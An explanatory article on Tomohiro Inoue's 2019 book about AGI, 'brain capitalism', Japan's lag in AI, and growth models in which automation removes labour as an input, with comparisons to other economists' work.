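# Tomohiro Inoue's "The Pure Mechanised Economy" (2019): brain capitalism and Japan's decline

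## What is the book, and what does it set out to show?

*純粋機械化経済: 頭脳資本主義と日本の没落* ("The Pure Mechanised Economy: Brain Capitalism and the Decline of Japan") is a 2019 book by the Japanese macroeconomist Tomohiro Inoue about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the wealth of countries. Inoue argues that countries that succeed with AI will grow very fast while the rest stagnate, and that Japan risks being among those that stagnate.

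A pure mechanised economy (純粋機械化経済) is one in which AI and robots produce without human labour. No country has one yet. Brain capitalism (頭脳資本主義) is an economy in which profits and national income depend more on the quality of people's brainwork than on the number of workers. Because brain capitalism still relies on people working, it has to come before the pure mechanised economy.

Nikkei published the book in 2019 and reissued it in February 2022 as a two-volume paperback (270 and 311 pages). The National Diet Library, Japan's national library, catalogues the paperback, Inoue's *純粋機械化経済* (2022), as the 2019 book divided in two, with no revision recorded. Small corrections would not appear in a catalogue note, but it is still safest to treat the paperback's forecasts as made in 2019.

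### From computing to growth theory

Inoue studied computer science at Keio University and worked at an IT company before going to graduate school in economics at Waseda University. He received his doctorate there in 2011, taught at Waseda, and has been an associate professor at Komazawa University in Tokyo since 2017, according to the career note in his *なぜAI時代にディレクションワークが爆発的に増大するか？* (2025), an article on the office work that AI will leave to people. His field is macroeconomics, specifically the theory of growth and money.

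Inoue became known for his 2016 book *人工知能と経済の未来* ("Artificial Intelligence and the Future of the Economy"). In its subtitle, he predicted a great collapse of employment in 2030. Ten years later he summed up the book's thesis in *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方* ("Work in the society of 2050"), a set of slides on the website of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do many kinds of task as people do, to appear around 2030. Explosive economic growth would then become possible, and AI would cause severe unemployment. Demand may fail to keep up with supply, which would bring on a deep deflationary slump, because machines can increase output without increasing anybody's wages, and people who have lost their wages buy less. He concludes that a basic income, a regular and unconditional cash payment to every individual,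 is needed.

Unlike that summary, the 2019 book discusses Japan in particular and how some countries do better than others, and it sets both in a history that starts in the Stone Age. Inoue had already written about the split between countries. In *The Second Great Divergence* (2015), he worked out what would happen to growth, jobs and incomes if AGI could replace human labour perfectly. In a conference paper with the same title, he compared the coming split with the "great divergence" that the historian Kenneth Pomeranz described between economies that industrialised and economies that did not. A journal version followed in 2017, with an abstract that hardly differs from the 2015 one. The book's theory of growth was therefore about four years old when the book came out, and it predates chatbots that could write an essay.

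### What Inoue means by AGI

Until recently every AI was what Inoue calls single-task AI (特化型AI). A program that plays shogi, or Japanese chess, can do nothing else, while a person can play shogi, tell a cat from a dog, do the accounts and talk to a customer. Inoue's case rests on this difference. He argues in the 2025 article that when a machine took over somebody's work in the past, the worker could move to another job because human intelligence is general. Technological unemployment, the unemployment that new technology causes, therefore stayed local and temporary. An AGI would be general too, so it could already be doing whatever job the displaced worker moved to.

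Inoue's definition of AGI has shifted over the years, which affects how one reads the book. In August 2016 he gave a talk at an event sponsored by Hitachi. Hitachi's report on the event, *「人工知能の経済学」視点で考える第4次産業革命*, describes AGI as a machine that thinks and judges for itself, and gives two methods for building one modelled on the brain. Whole brain emulation would copy the brain's network of 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses into software. Whole brain architecture would imitate the brain more loosely, with a machine-learning module for each major part and a design that connects them. The 2030 forecast came from whole brain architecture, which its supporters expected to complete around then.

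By 2025 Inoue no longer defined AGI by reference to the brain. He defined it as AI that can do most of the tasks possible on a computer at least as well as the average specialist in each. The 2026 slides lower the standard to most of what an average worker can do on a computer. Both definitions emphasise the range of tasks an AI can do over exceptional ability in any one of them. Inoue sets aside the proposal that AGI must be able to make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, because a machine can replace a great many employees long before it can do that. He has also changed his view of how AGI will arrive, and now expects it to grow out of generative AI and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves). His predicted date has changed much less. In 2016 it was 2030, in 2025 he thought 2027 possible, and the slides give "around 2030" with a question mark. He kept roughly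 the same date after giving up the brain-based reasoning behind it, so the date may never have depended much on that reasoning.

An AGI of this kind runs on a computer and cannot paint a wall or water a plant. Inoue calls a machine that can do such physical tasks a general-purpose robot (汎用ロボット). In *How will artificial general intelligence change the economy?*, Inoue (2025) assigns white-collar jobs to AGI and blue-collar jobs to the robots. He expects the robots to come later, some time in the 2030s, partly because robots still struggle to pick up a tomato or fold a shirt. He gives more weight to cost, since somebody has to buy, install, power and maintain each robot, whereas software can reach users worldwide as soon as it exists.

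### Three stages of economy

Inoue divides economic history by what goes into production. The slides contain a diagram for each stage.

Inoue calls the economy before the Industrial Revolution "pre-mechanised". People produce by labour and technique, as in cottage industry, and consume what they make. In the mechanised economy, which has lasted from the Industrial Revolution until now, machines and human labour produce together. People consume part of the output and invest the rest in more machines, which raise output again, but investment cannot increase the supply of workers in the same way. In the pure mechanised economy, AI and robots replace labour, so the economy can produce all its own inputs and the cycle of output and investment no longer involves people.

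The slides date this last stage from the appearance of AGI, which is too early by Inoue's own definitions. If AGI does only computer work, builders and care workers will still be needed when it arrives, and the economy will become purely mechanised only once general-purpose robots have spread. The 2015 and 2017 papers avoid this problem by assuming that AGI substitutes perfectly for all human labour. Inoue does not think this will literally happen, and in the slides he pictures a small minority still working in 2050. "Pure" is best taken as a limit that an economy approaches, and the interesting dispute is over how close it has to come before growth changes in kind.

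Another term that applies to the existing mechanised economy is intangible investment, which is spending on lasting assets that have no physical form, such as research, software, data, design and staff training. A carmaker makes a tangible investment when it buys a press and an intangible one when it pays engineers to write the software that runs the press. Intangible investment matters for brain capitalism because it is how a firm turns brainwork into something it can keep using.

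### The argument in eight chapters

The first paperback volume contains chapters 1 to 3, and the second, Inoue's *純粋機械化経済* (2022), contains chapters 4 to 8. The chapter titles, several of which are questions, show the order of the argument, and Inoue's talks and articles show how he reasons about most of the same questions.

Inoue starts with Japan. Chapter 1 is titled "Can Japan turn the tables in the AI age?", and the word for "turn the tables", 逆転, is used of a team that comes from behind to win, so the title presupposes that Japan is losing. Koichi Takahashi, an AI researcher at the research institute Riken who shared the programme with Inoue at the Hitachi event, had a similar worry. He warned that Japan could drop out of the ranks of developed countries unless it gave AI priority in its economic and science policy. Takahashi thought it would be hard to catch up with Google or Facebook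 on internet data, but he saw an opening in data from the physical world, which sociable robots might collect.

Whether anyone can turn the tables depends on what the technology will be able to do, which is the subject of chapter 2, "How close can artificial intelligence come to human beings?" In his 2025 article, Inoue answers that it can come very close, with one gap. AI judges from data, and data contain only the tastes and discomforts that people have already expressed. He doubts that an AI could have invented the back-scratcher, because its data would not show that backs itch where hands cannot reach unless somebody had said so. This limit is real but narrow, since somebody has to say so only once, and it will not keep many people in employment.

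Chapter 3 addresses the question "Will artificial intelligence take people's jobs?" The headline of a magazine article Inoue wrote in 2015 said that in thirty years only a tenth of the population would be able to work, but his reasoning is more careful. In the 2016 talk he pointed out that the well-known study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University lists the occupations that computers could technically take over, and that employers will keep workers as long as machines cost more. He expected the safest jobs to be in creative work, management and hospitality, though even there he thought only some workers would keep their advantage. A few bartenders, for example, would continue to outdo the machines while others lost to them. He also expected the automation of physical work to take time. Inoue (2021), in *Why Basic Income Is Essential in the AI Era*, expected the technology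 for almost fully automated logistics to be ready around 2030 and to need some fifteen more years to spread, which puts near-complete automation at about 2045.

The next chapter, "The economic theory of technological unemployment and inequality", explains why job losses might not correct themselves this time. Economists usually respond to such fears by pointing out that labour-saving machines also make products cheaper, so people buy more of them. Inoue accepts this but asks how strong the effect is. Suppose a machine halves the labour needed for each unit of some good. If the lower price doubles sales, employment in that trade stays the same. If sales rise by only a fifth, employment falls by 40 per cent. Demand for luxuries can respond strongly to price, while demand for necessities responds little. Historically, when machines raised productivity in a sector and demand reached its ceiling,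 workers moved to the next sector, from farming to industry and then from industry to services. Inoue's slides show this sequence with a question mark after services. He also links the replacement of workers by machines to inequality. In his 2017 paper, if AGI is a perfect substitute for human labour, the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, approaches zero, and owners of capital receive nearly everything.

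The argument up to this point concerns people within one country. Chapter 5, "The Neolithic great divergence: how the greatest folly in human history began", turns to differences between societies. The folly is presumably farming, which by a familiar argument left early farmers working harder and eating worse than the foragers before them. This history is relevant to a book about AI because Inoue compares AI with the largest economic changes in human history. In 2016 he called the first industrial revolution the largest change in economic structure since human beings settled in one place, and he expected the AI revolution to match it. He does not rank the computer and the internet as highly, though he counts them as a third industrial revolution beginning in 1995.

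Chapter 6, "The great divergence of the industrial age: why did the Industrial Revolution happen in Britain and not in China?", takes up Pomeranz's question. In his slides, Inoue summarises the divergence: Western countries that industrialised successfully set off on a rising path, while countries in Asia and elsewhere stagnated and came under Western domination. He expects stagnant countries to fall under the power of rising ones again. He connects the episodes through the idea of a general-purpose technology, one that affects every industry and sets off a chain of further inventions. Dentsu-ho, the online magazine of the advertising company Dentsu, attributes to him the view that such technologies, including steam and most recently AI, drive industrial revolutions.

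Chapter 7, "The great divergence of the AI age: explosive economic growth", makes the case for a third divergence from economic theory, because the two earlier ones show only that another is conceivable. The chapter also connects the two halves of the book. In Inoue's theory, growth can accelerate because labour is no longer a necessary input. That same change threatens workers in chapters 3 and 4, so a country cannot have the faster growth without the threat. The publisher's summary dates this divergence to 2030. Given what Inoue wrote in 2021 about warehouses and lorries, 2030 can only be the year in which countries' growth rates begin to diverge.

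The last chapter is titled "The role of the state in the AI age: will the state or the platform companies hold the centre?" Platform companies are firms such as Google that run the online services on which other businesses depend. According to the publisher, Inoue discusses what states must do for people to become better off. He has recommended basic income as the remedy since 2015, but the chapter's title raises a prior problem, since a government can distribute the proceeds of a mechanised economy only if it has some power over the companies that own the machines.

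## What is brain capitalism, and why does Inoue say Japan is falling behind?

Inoue thinks brain capitalism helps to explain Japan's decline, which is why the book's subtitle pairs them. In slides with almost the same title as chapter 1, he applies the term to a company's sales as well as to a country's GDP. He illustrates it by comparing Google, which had 50,000 employees, with General Motors, which had 220,000.

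The example makes the definition easier to defend as a claim about profits than as one about sales. In 2013 and 2014, when the two companies had roughly those numbers of staff, General Motors, with its larger workforce, sold more than twice as much as Google, but Google made more than twice the profit.

Inoue did not invent the term "brain capitalism". In a September 2018 talk at Japan's land ministry, he spoke of it as a phrase that people already used. The likely source is Takuya Matsuda, an astrophysicist and emeritus professor at Kobe University. His name opens the slide that introduces the term, though Inoue does not state outright that Matsuda coined it. The idea is older than the phrase, and the same slide lists two related concepts, "cognitive capitalism" and the "knowledge-value society" that the writer Taichi Sakaiya was describing in the 1980s.

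### How a few people come to earn what a workforce once earned

Suppose twenty programmers spend a year writing a booking system for hotels. They do the same work whether a hundred hotels use it or a hundred thousand. A carmaker needs far more steel, presses and people to sell a thousand times as many cars. In his slides for a 2018 lecture to AI researchers, Inoue explains this using marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer, which is close to zero for a digital service. Demand can therefore grow enormously while employment hardly grows, and the extra income goes to the highly skilled people who made the service.

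Low marginal cost lets a small staff serve a whole market, but it would not make anyone rich for long on its own, because a rival could copy the idea and undercut the price. Inoue adds network effects, which help a firm keep its market. A service becomes more useful to each user as more people use it, so the largest firm tends to get larger and may end up with a monopoly.

Inoue concludes that a technology can complement workers locally and still replace them across the economy. His example is a shopping site such as Amazon, which needs engineers to maintain it but also takes customers from shops, and so removes the work of shop assistants. For the same reason, he doubts that IT start-ups are a cure for unemployment, since a successful one may destroy more jobs than it creates. The effect can also cross borders, although Inoue does not develop this point. If the engineers work in Seattle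 and the shop assistants in Osaka, the new income goes to the United States while Japan loses wages.

Inoue told the land ministry that displaced workers were mostly moving into lower-paid work, although the shop assistants could in principle become engineers. He roughly equates low earners with physical work, middle earners with office work and high earners with brainwork, and he saw people who lost office jobs moving into physical work. Even moving up might not help most of them. In ordinary occupations most people earn middle incomes, while in creative occupations the largest group is at the bottom and very few people earn a lot. His diagram of creative incomes marks off a zone of people who make 100,000 yen a year or less. He expected incomes across the whole economy to shift towards the creative pattern, and saw the American distribution already starting to change.

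Susumu Hayashi of Kyoto University had described a similar process in *AIと社会の未来* (2017), a discussion paper for RIETI, a Japanese government research institute for economics. He observed that many American AI start-ups thought of AI as a powered suit for skilled professionals. An expert with several AIs as "apprentices" could do several jobs at once, and would take them from less skilled workers. In Hayashi's view, it is the people who own AI who take the jobs, not AI itself. His account is less gloomy about rich countries than Inoue's, however. He imagined an iPhone factory in the United States, run by a few advanced engineers and many AIs, that exports phones to China, and noted that it could equally be in Japan. If wages stop mattering much to the cost of a product, a country with expensive labour could win back manufacturing. It would still need the engineers, which is where Inoue thinks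 Japan is weak.

### Inoue's case against Japan

Inoue's slides on whether Japan can turn the tables date from November 2017 or later, and the last part of his 2018 talk has the same title as chapter 1 of the book. The slides and the talk give his reasoning about Japan in the two years before the book.

Inoue starts from the view that Japan lost the third industrial revolution, in computers and the internet, and he expects it to be at a disadvantage in the fourth, in AI. A table in the slides lists the country that dominated each earlier revolution: Britain with steam, the United States with the combustion engine and electric motor, and the United States again with computers. For AI he lists the United States, Germany, China and Japan, with a question mark after Japan. By September 2018 he had changed his forecast of the winner from the United States to China. He said that China was ahead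 of Japan in all of AI and IT, and that Japan was struggling just to keep up with the most advanced technology.

Inoue expects Japan to struggle as AI moves out of the computer and into robots, cars and factories, whereas the usual reply in Japan was that a country of manufacturers should do well there. He argues that every company will have to become an IT company, including those that were good at something else. He compares the self-driving car to the personal computer, where the firm that controlled the operating system controlled the industry, and he expects the same to happen with cars. He also warns against copying Germany's "Industry 4.0", a programme for digital manufacturing. Services make up more than 70 per cent of Japan's GDP, so better factories alone would leave most of the economy unchanged.

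The slides also contain a "smile curve", a common diagram in business studies that plots the value added at each stage of making a product. The curve is high at both ends, where research and design come first and branding and marketing come last, and low in the middle, where the product is assembled. Most of the activity at the two ends is intangible investment. A country that excels at assembly has therefore specialised in the stage that adds the least value.

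One reason Inoue gives for Japan falling behind is its level of computer skills. In the OECD's 2013 survey of adult skills, which covered 24 countries, Japan came first in literacy and numeracy but tenth in solving problems with IT. That ranking is based on the share of all adults who reached the upper levels, and more than a third of the Japanese adults surveyed did not take the test on a computer. Those who did had the highest average score of any country. The large number of adults who avoided computers is a real problem for an economy that has to digitise its offices and shops, but the ranking is weak evidence that Japan lacks highly capable people.

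Inoue's evidence on research is stronger. He reproduces graphs from a 2015 study by Nagayasu Toyoda of how cuts in government operating grants had affected the national universities, then warns on a slide that Japan has no future if it is stingy with research and education. He also cites a newspaper report that academics had less and less time for research. In the 2018 talk he linked this lack of time to a fall in the number of papers, and mentioned how worn down the regional national universities were. He thought offices had a similar problem, because meetings and paperwork took up time people could have spent on creative work. In his view, Japanese firms needed to get rid of paper and then adopt IT before they took up AI.

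Finally, Inoue said Japan had not managed to join the worldwide scramble for brains. As an example of that scramble, he cited Google's $400 million purchase of the London AI company DeepMind in 2014. He ended the 2018 lecture by saying that Japan's future was in the hands of AI researchers, among whom he counted business people who put AI to use.

### Was he right about Japan in 2019?

Japanese officials agreed with Inoue that Japan was behind. *AI白書2019*, a white paper from the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), describes Japan as far behind the United States and China, and its preface claims that mastering AI has become key to the fate of countries and industries. Japanese companies were using AI in a few leading sectors, but it had not spread much further. An agency whose job is to promote IT has an interest in raising the alarm, but its diagnosis is useful because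 it differs from Inoue's. IPA mainly blamed staff who did not understand AI, executives who would not commit to it, and a public that was slow to accept it, rather than a shortage of brilliant researchers. The OECD results fit that account fairly well.

Japan also had few AI researchers. Kamata, of the education ministry's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, examined the 1,589 papers at the February 2020 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the largest conferences in the field. According to the news article *AI分野の遅れ鮮明に*, only 2 per cent of the papers had a first author who appeared to be Japanese, while 57 per cent had one who appeared to be Chinese. Counted by the country where the first author worked, China had 680 papers and the United States 434.

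The two ways of counting give different totals for China, which is relevant to the scramble for brains that Inoue describes. Fifty-seven per cent of 1,589 is about 900 papers, so more than 200 of those with Chinese first authors came from institutions outside China. China was training more AI researchers than it employed, and other countries benefited. One conference is a narrow sample and a count of papers doesn't measure their quality, but correcting for these limits could not plausibly make Japan's 2 per cent a strong position.

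Kazuyuki Motohashi, in *日米中の科学技術力比較と経済安全保障問題に対するインプリケーション* (2022), looked at research papers more broadly and found that Japan's scientific strength had fallen a long way relative to the United States and China. He singles out computer science, including AI and machine learning, as an area where Japan lags. Like Inoue, he connects the fall to stagnant public spending on research. He also says Japanese academics had been slow to build international ties, a cause that Inoue's slides leave out and that more money alone would not fix. American and Chinese researchers, by contrast, kept working closely together even as their governments distanced themselves from each other.

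### Where the three countries stand now

Inoue's forecast that China would overtake the United States has not come true. In late 2026 the strongest AI models are American. The best models with weights anyone can download are Chinese, and they are some months behind. Japan leads in neither group. Still, China has become a serious competitor. In April 2025, Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired the Japanese government's AI strategy council, presented *AIの最新動向とエコシステムの展開* (2025), and his review of technical trends opened with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from that January.

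Japanese companies' language models are the most obvious evidence against Inoue's pessimism, but how much they count depends on whether the companies trained them from scratch or adapted foreign ones. The Tokyo company ELYZA made Llama-3-ELYZA-JP in 2024 by further training Llama 3, a model from the American company Meta. Preferred Networks, through a subsidiary, trained PLaMo-100B from scratch the same year, which is better evidence that Japan has people who can do the fundamental work. Yet an adapted model may be just as useful to a Japanese insurer or hospital, and adapting foreign models makes sense if the main problem was the one IPA described, too little use of AI. The drawback, which Inoue also saw in car operating systems, is that part of the profit and most of the control may stay with the company that made the original model.

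The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (自由民主党) seems to be weighing the same choice. The first change of direction listed in its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) is from "sovereign AI", which usually means models that a country builds and runs for itself, to "AI sovereignty". The new phrase suggests that the party now cares more about keeping control over the AI that Japan uses, whoever made it. That would be more modest than Inoue's aim of reversing Japan's position.

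Another problem for the idea of brain capitalism is that producing AI takes more than talent. Makoto Shiono and his colleagues at the Institute of Geoeconomics, a Tokyo think tank, compared the United States, China, Europe and Japan in *生成AIの開発競争をめぐる地経学* (2025). Shiono argues there that AI becomes national power only in combination with money, talent, computing resources and institutions. When Inoue was writing about the purchase of DeepMind, it was reasonable to think that a country could enter the field by hiring a few dozen exceptional people. Today those people would also need an enormous number of chips and the electricity to run them. Talent still matters, but the cost of entry now looks more like that of heavy industry, and a country can fall behind for lack of capital as well as talent. By 2025, Inoue himself was recommending that Japan put national funds into developing AGI.

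### Is this why Japan has stagnated?

In 2018, Inoue blamed Japan's slow growth on deflation and an ageing population with few births. He put that growth at about 0.9 per cent a year, against about 2 per cent in the United States. He also said that no statistics yet showed AI raising productivity or growth in Japan as a whole, and that he expected none before 2025 at the earliest and more probably around 2030. The book's subtitle may suggest that brain capitalism already explains Japan's long stagnation, but the decline it refers to is mostly a forecast, and the past stagnation is not evidence for it.

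The economist Tsutomu Miyagawa's account of those decades is closer to Inoue's view of what Japan should have been doing. The first half of Miyagawa (2024), in *Transforming the Japanese Economy through Investment*, is headed "Long-term Stagnation without Investment". He calls the Japanese system "amateur capitalism" and wants firms to digitise and start investing in their people again. This supports Inoue's complaint that Japan has invested too little in what makes workers more productive. It gives less support to Inoue's emphasis on a worldwide contest for exceptional talent, because digitisation and staff training concern every ordinary company, and a country could become a good deal richer through them without having a famous AI laboratory.

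The think tank NIRA offers a related explanation in *日本だけがなぜ成長できないのか？* ("Why Is Japan Alone Unable to Grow?", 2025). It suggests that too few new businesses start in Japan to create new markets and add to GDP. If that is right, the shortage also hurts Japan under brain capitalism, because the firms that profit most from software have often been new ones.

Ryutaro Kono, chief economist at BNP Paribas Securities in Tokyo, rejects the claim, often repeated by Japan's economic elite, that wages cannot rise until productivity does. In the preface to his book *日本経済の死角* ("The Blind Spot of the Japanese Economy"), posted online by BNP Paribas (2025), he compares output per hour with real pay per hour from 1998 to 2023. Japanese productivity rose by 30 per cent, while real hourly pay stayed flat, or fell by about 3 per cent if recent inflation is included. In the United States, productivity rose by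 50 per cent and real pay by a little under 30 per cent.

His figures allow a rough estimate of how much each factor matters. American workers' pay rose about three-fifths as much as productivity. At the same ratio, Japan's smaller productivity growth would have raised its workers' pay by about 18 per cent, and American productivity growth would have raised it by about 30 per cent. By this estimate, Japanese workers lost more pay from the failure to pass gains on to them than from slow productivity growth. They actually received none of the gains, and at that ratio faster productivity growth would not have raised their pay.

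Some of the gap between pay and productivity may come from how each is adjusted for prices. Economists usually adjust pay for the prices of what households buy, and output for the prices of what the country produces. Japan imports most of its fuel and much of its food, so when the yen falls, household prices can rise faster than the prices of Japanese output. Pay then lags behind productivity even if employers keep no larger share than before. Japanese workers would be no better off if this explained part of the gap. In *実質賃金の引き上げ* (2025), NIRA likewise finds that real wages per person have stagnated for thirty years while those of other leading economies grew, and points to several structural causes.

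Kono's comparison weakens the hope that catching up in AI would automatically raise Japanese workers' pay. It leaves Inoue's fears about distribution intact, and even makes them look milder than what has happened in the recent past. It also counts against brain capitalism as the explanation of that past. If a few highly skilled people were taking the gains, the gap between productivity and pay should be wider in the United States, which has gone much further than Japan in software and AI, but the gap is wider in Japan.

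## Why would human-level AI split the world's economies apart?

The AI divergence is the third in Inoue's book but the second in his papers, where he starts counting from Pomeranz's Great Divergence. In his 2016 paper, Inoue characterises each kind of economy by its inputs to production and whether people can make more of them.

From about 10,000 BC, settled societies lived by farming, which takes labour and land, and people cannot produce more land. Better techniques raised harvests, but people then had more children, and the extra food went to feeding them. Economists call this the Malthusian trap, after Thomas Malthus, and it kept income per person close to subsistence until the Industrial Revolution. The Neolithic divergence was presumably between farmers and foragers, and it increased the number of farmers without making them richer.

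Industry replaced land with machines, and factories could make more machines. Britain's population grew faster than ever before, but output grew faster still, so incomes kept rising. In Inoue's account, Asia and Africa became poorer because the West plundered them, so the first divergence had a political cause as well as a technical one. Electricity and computers later changed daily life but not the structure of production, because production still needed people. AGI, with robots, would remove the need for human labour, the one remaining input that an economy cannot manufacture.

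### How growth comes to accelerate

Economists often describe an economy that needs both machines and people with a Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is a year's output, K is capital (the stock of machines and buildings), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α, often put at about a third, measures how much output depends on capital. In Inoue's 2018 slides, two machines and five workers make three cars, and doubling both to four machines and ten workers makes six. If only the machines double and α is a third, output rises to only about 3.8 cars. Each extra machine adds less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns.

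In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, a country invests part of its output in new machines, but the more machines it has, the more wear out each year and the less output each new one adds. Eventually new investment only keeps capital in step with the workforce and technology. After that, only better technology can keep raising output per person, and Inoue puts long-run growth at roughly the rate of technical progress. He thinks China, India and post-war Japan could grow by 7 or 10 per cent a year because they were still building up their capital, while Japan and the United States now grow by 1 or 2 per cent because they have finished doing so.

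If AI and robots can do all the work, L drops out and the equation becomes Y = AK. In this AK model, doubling the machines doubles output however many there already are, because the new machines need no operators. Inoue's 2026 slides add two equations, in which a dot means change per year:

K̇ = sY − δK

Ȧ/A = g

Here s is the share of output that goes into investment, δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, and g is the rate at which technology improves. After t years, A has grown from its starting level A₀ to A₀e^(gt), where e is about 2.718.

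The growth rate follows in two steps. Because Y is A multiplied by K, output grows at the sum of their growth rates, g + K̇/K. Dividing the capital equation by K, and writing A for Y/K, gives K̇/K = sA − δ. Therefore:

Ẏ/Y = sA₀e^(gt) − δ + g

The first term rises every year while the other two stay fixed, so growth keeps accelerating. For illustration, let s = 0.25, A₀ = 1/3, δ = 0.05 and g = 0.01 (these numbers are not Inoue's). The last column shows a country that keeps growing at 2 per cent.

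| Years after the switch | Growth rate | Output (start = 1) | Output at steady 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 7.2% | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 11.2% | 86 | 3.3 |

Technology improves by only 1 per cent a year in this example, so the acceleration does not depend on AI making itself ever more intelligent. Even with no technical progress, output would grow by 3.3 per cent a year for ever, whereas Solow's economy would stop growing.

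The result depends on A₀, which measures how much a given value of machines can produce without human labour. Machines therefore have to be cheap as well as capable for growth to take off. If robots are expensive and A₀ is only 1/5, growth starts at 1 per cent and takes about 18 years to reach 2 per cent, and firms would keep hiring people in the meantime.

### What would be left for people to do?

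In Inoue's 2017 paper, the employment rate and the labour share both approach zero. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) gives a simple case in which the labour share approaches zero even though everybody still works. Output is AK + BL, where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and B is what each worker produces and earns. Labour's share of income shrinks because the number of machines grows while the number of people does not. If people remain even slightly different from machines, wages can rise quickly, because abundant machines make the remaining human contribution more valuable. Wages may fall, however, if land is scarce.

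Pay can therefore be decent even when labour's share of output is tiny. In the illustration above, 1 per cent of output after 60 years is worth more than 60 per cent of output at the start. Employment would disappear too only if wages fell below what people will accept, or if people had enough income from elsewhere to stop working.

Long before that, job losses depend on how much demand rises as prices fall and on whether displaced workers can move to another sector. In his slides, Inoue also dismisses the popular distinction between AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them. An AI that helps a consultant by drafting presentations also replaces anyone whose whole job was drafting them. In both cases, the same output takes fewer hours of work.

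Workers already find it difficult to move between occupations. In his 2025 article, Inoue reports that Japan had about 0.32 openings per applicant for general office work and about five per applicant for construction work. If AGI arrives before capable robots, it will add to the surplus of office workers without relieving the shortage of construction workers.

Radiology shows that predictions of job losses from AI can be premature. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, and automating some of their tasks can make the others more valuable. Jones expects wages to fall where AI takes over every task in a job, as with Uber drivers.

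Inoue thinks some creative, managerial and caring jobs will remain, but some of his reasons are stronger than others. For physical services, he gives the example of a robot hairdresser. Heads vary, the cut has to be accurate to a millimetre and can't be undone, customers disagree about what looks good, and a mistake could injure someone. These are serious obstacles, though engineers may overcome most of them. For management, he argues that people must keep the important decisions for as long as AI might get out of control. That is a good reason, but a company may still hand those decisions to AI if its rivals do so and decide faster.

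His case for creative work rests on the same limit as the back-scratcher example. He doubts that an AI that had studied every earlier painting would have recognised the appeal of Impressionism, whereas a human painter can consult her own reactions. The 2026 slides extend this to the sweeping claim that AI cannot produce new and original content, products or businesses.

Recent work in mathematics counts against the broad claim that AI cannot produce anything new. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that by August 2026 AI systems had begun producing original proofs on long-standing open problems. Mathematicians had failed to find such proofs for decades, so the proofs cannot have been in the training data. Inoue's own timeline also includes AI scientists and a "crisis of scientists", which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

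A narrower claim about taste still holds. In 2018 Inoue divided inspiration into unconsciously combining ideas and judging the result by feeling. Mathematics does not need the feeling, because a proof is either valid or not, and a computer can often check it. But a style of painting succeeds only if people come to like it. Even then, an AI could generate a thousand styles and let the public choose. People would still be needed as an audience, but they would not be paid for it.

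### Can the last human tasks hold growth back?

The strongest objection to Inoue's model concerns the tasks that machines cannot do. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from William Baumol's "cost disease". As farms and factories become more productive, their products get cheaper and take up a smaller share of spending, while services that improve slowly take up a larger share. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, nearly all tasks can be automated while growth stays steady and capital's share of income stays well below 100 per cent.

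How much the remaining tasks matter depends on whether more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that it mostly cannot. On their assumptions, if machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of American GDP, GDP would rise by less than a fifth, because the other two-thirds of the economy would be no more productive than before. If machines eventually took over all but 5 per cent of tasks, output would end up about 3.6 times as large, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at that 5 per cent.

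If machines can take over every task, however, Jones and Tonetti's economy turns into an AK economy with rising A, which is Inoue's model. They disagree with him more about how fast an economy gets there than about where it ends up. When they project the history of American business forward, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. When they assume that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. The projections differ mainly in how much faster machines improve than people, 3.6 per cent a year in the first and 9.5 per cent in the second, and nobody yet knows which rate suits AI.

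Past growth supports the slower projection. Jones observes that American growth stayed at about 2 per cent a year through the introduction of electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. But these technologies automated production only partially, and people remained essential to it, so the record can't settle what happens under complete automation.

Binder expects a much faster change. He uses 2017 American government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast those industries could reproduce themselves if machines did all the work, and finds that output could double roughly every year. He argues that if people were still necessary for one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers.

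That reply works for tasks that displaced workers can learn, but less well for tasks that demand rare skills. Also, Binder is measuring physical output, whereas Jones and Tonetti are measuring GDP. Robots and steel could multiply while GDP rose much more slowly, because goods get cheaper as they become abundant.

Binder's economy grows faster than the 4.3 per cent in the illustration mostly because it saves more. If the illustrative economy reinvested everything it produced, its growth would start at 29 per cent. Binder's economy also builds mainly machinery and factories, which reproduce themselves faster than a capital stock that includes houses. He accepts that people would want to consume something, and calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. He thinks overall production would take several years to double the first time, starting from today's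 factories.

Trammell and Korinek help to show which assumptions matter. Under almost any standard model, growth speeds up dramatically once machines can substitute for labour well enough to multiply without it. The effect of automating research alone is less certain, and one common estimate implies that it would not even sustain steady growth if the population stayed constant. Scarce natural resources can limit the growth rate, but the limit may be very high. If land earns 5 per cent of income and technology improves by 1 per cent a year, their formula gives a limit of 20 per cent a year, which the economy in their example would take more than a century to reach.

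### Would other countries be left behind?

Other countries may be able to keep up with a fast-growing one by buying or copying the technology it uses. Inoue expects AGI software to spread much faster than robots, which he thinks will be especially slow to reach developing countries and small firms. If he is right, a shortage of robots and of the money to buy them would divide countries more than a shortage of AI.

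The AK model does give one reason for a lasting gap. Diminishing returns help poor countries catch up, because a country with few machines gains more from each new one than a country with many. An AK economy has no diminishing returns, so latecomers lack this advantage and the leader keeps its head start.

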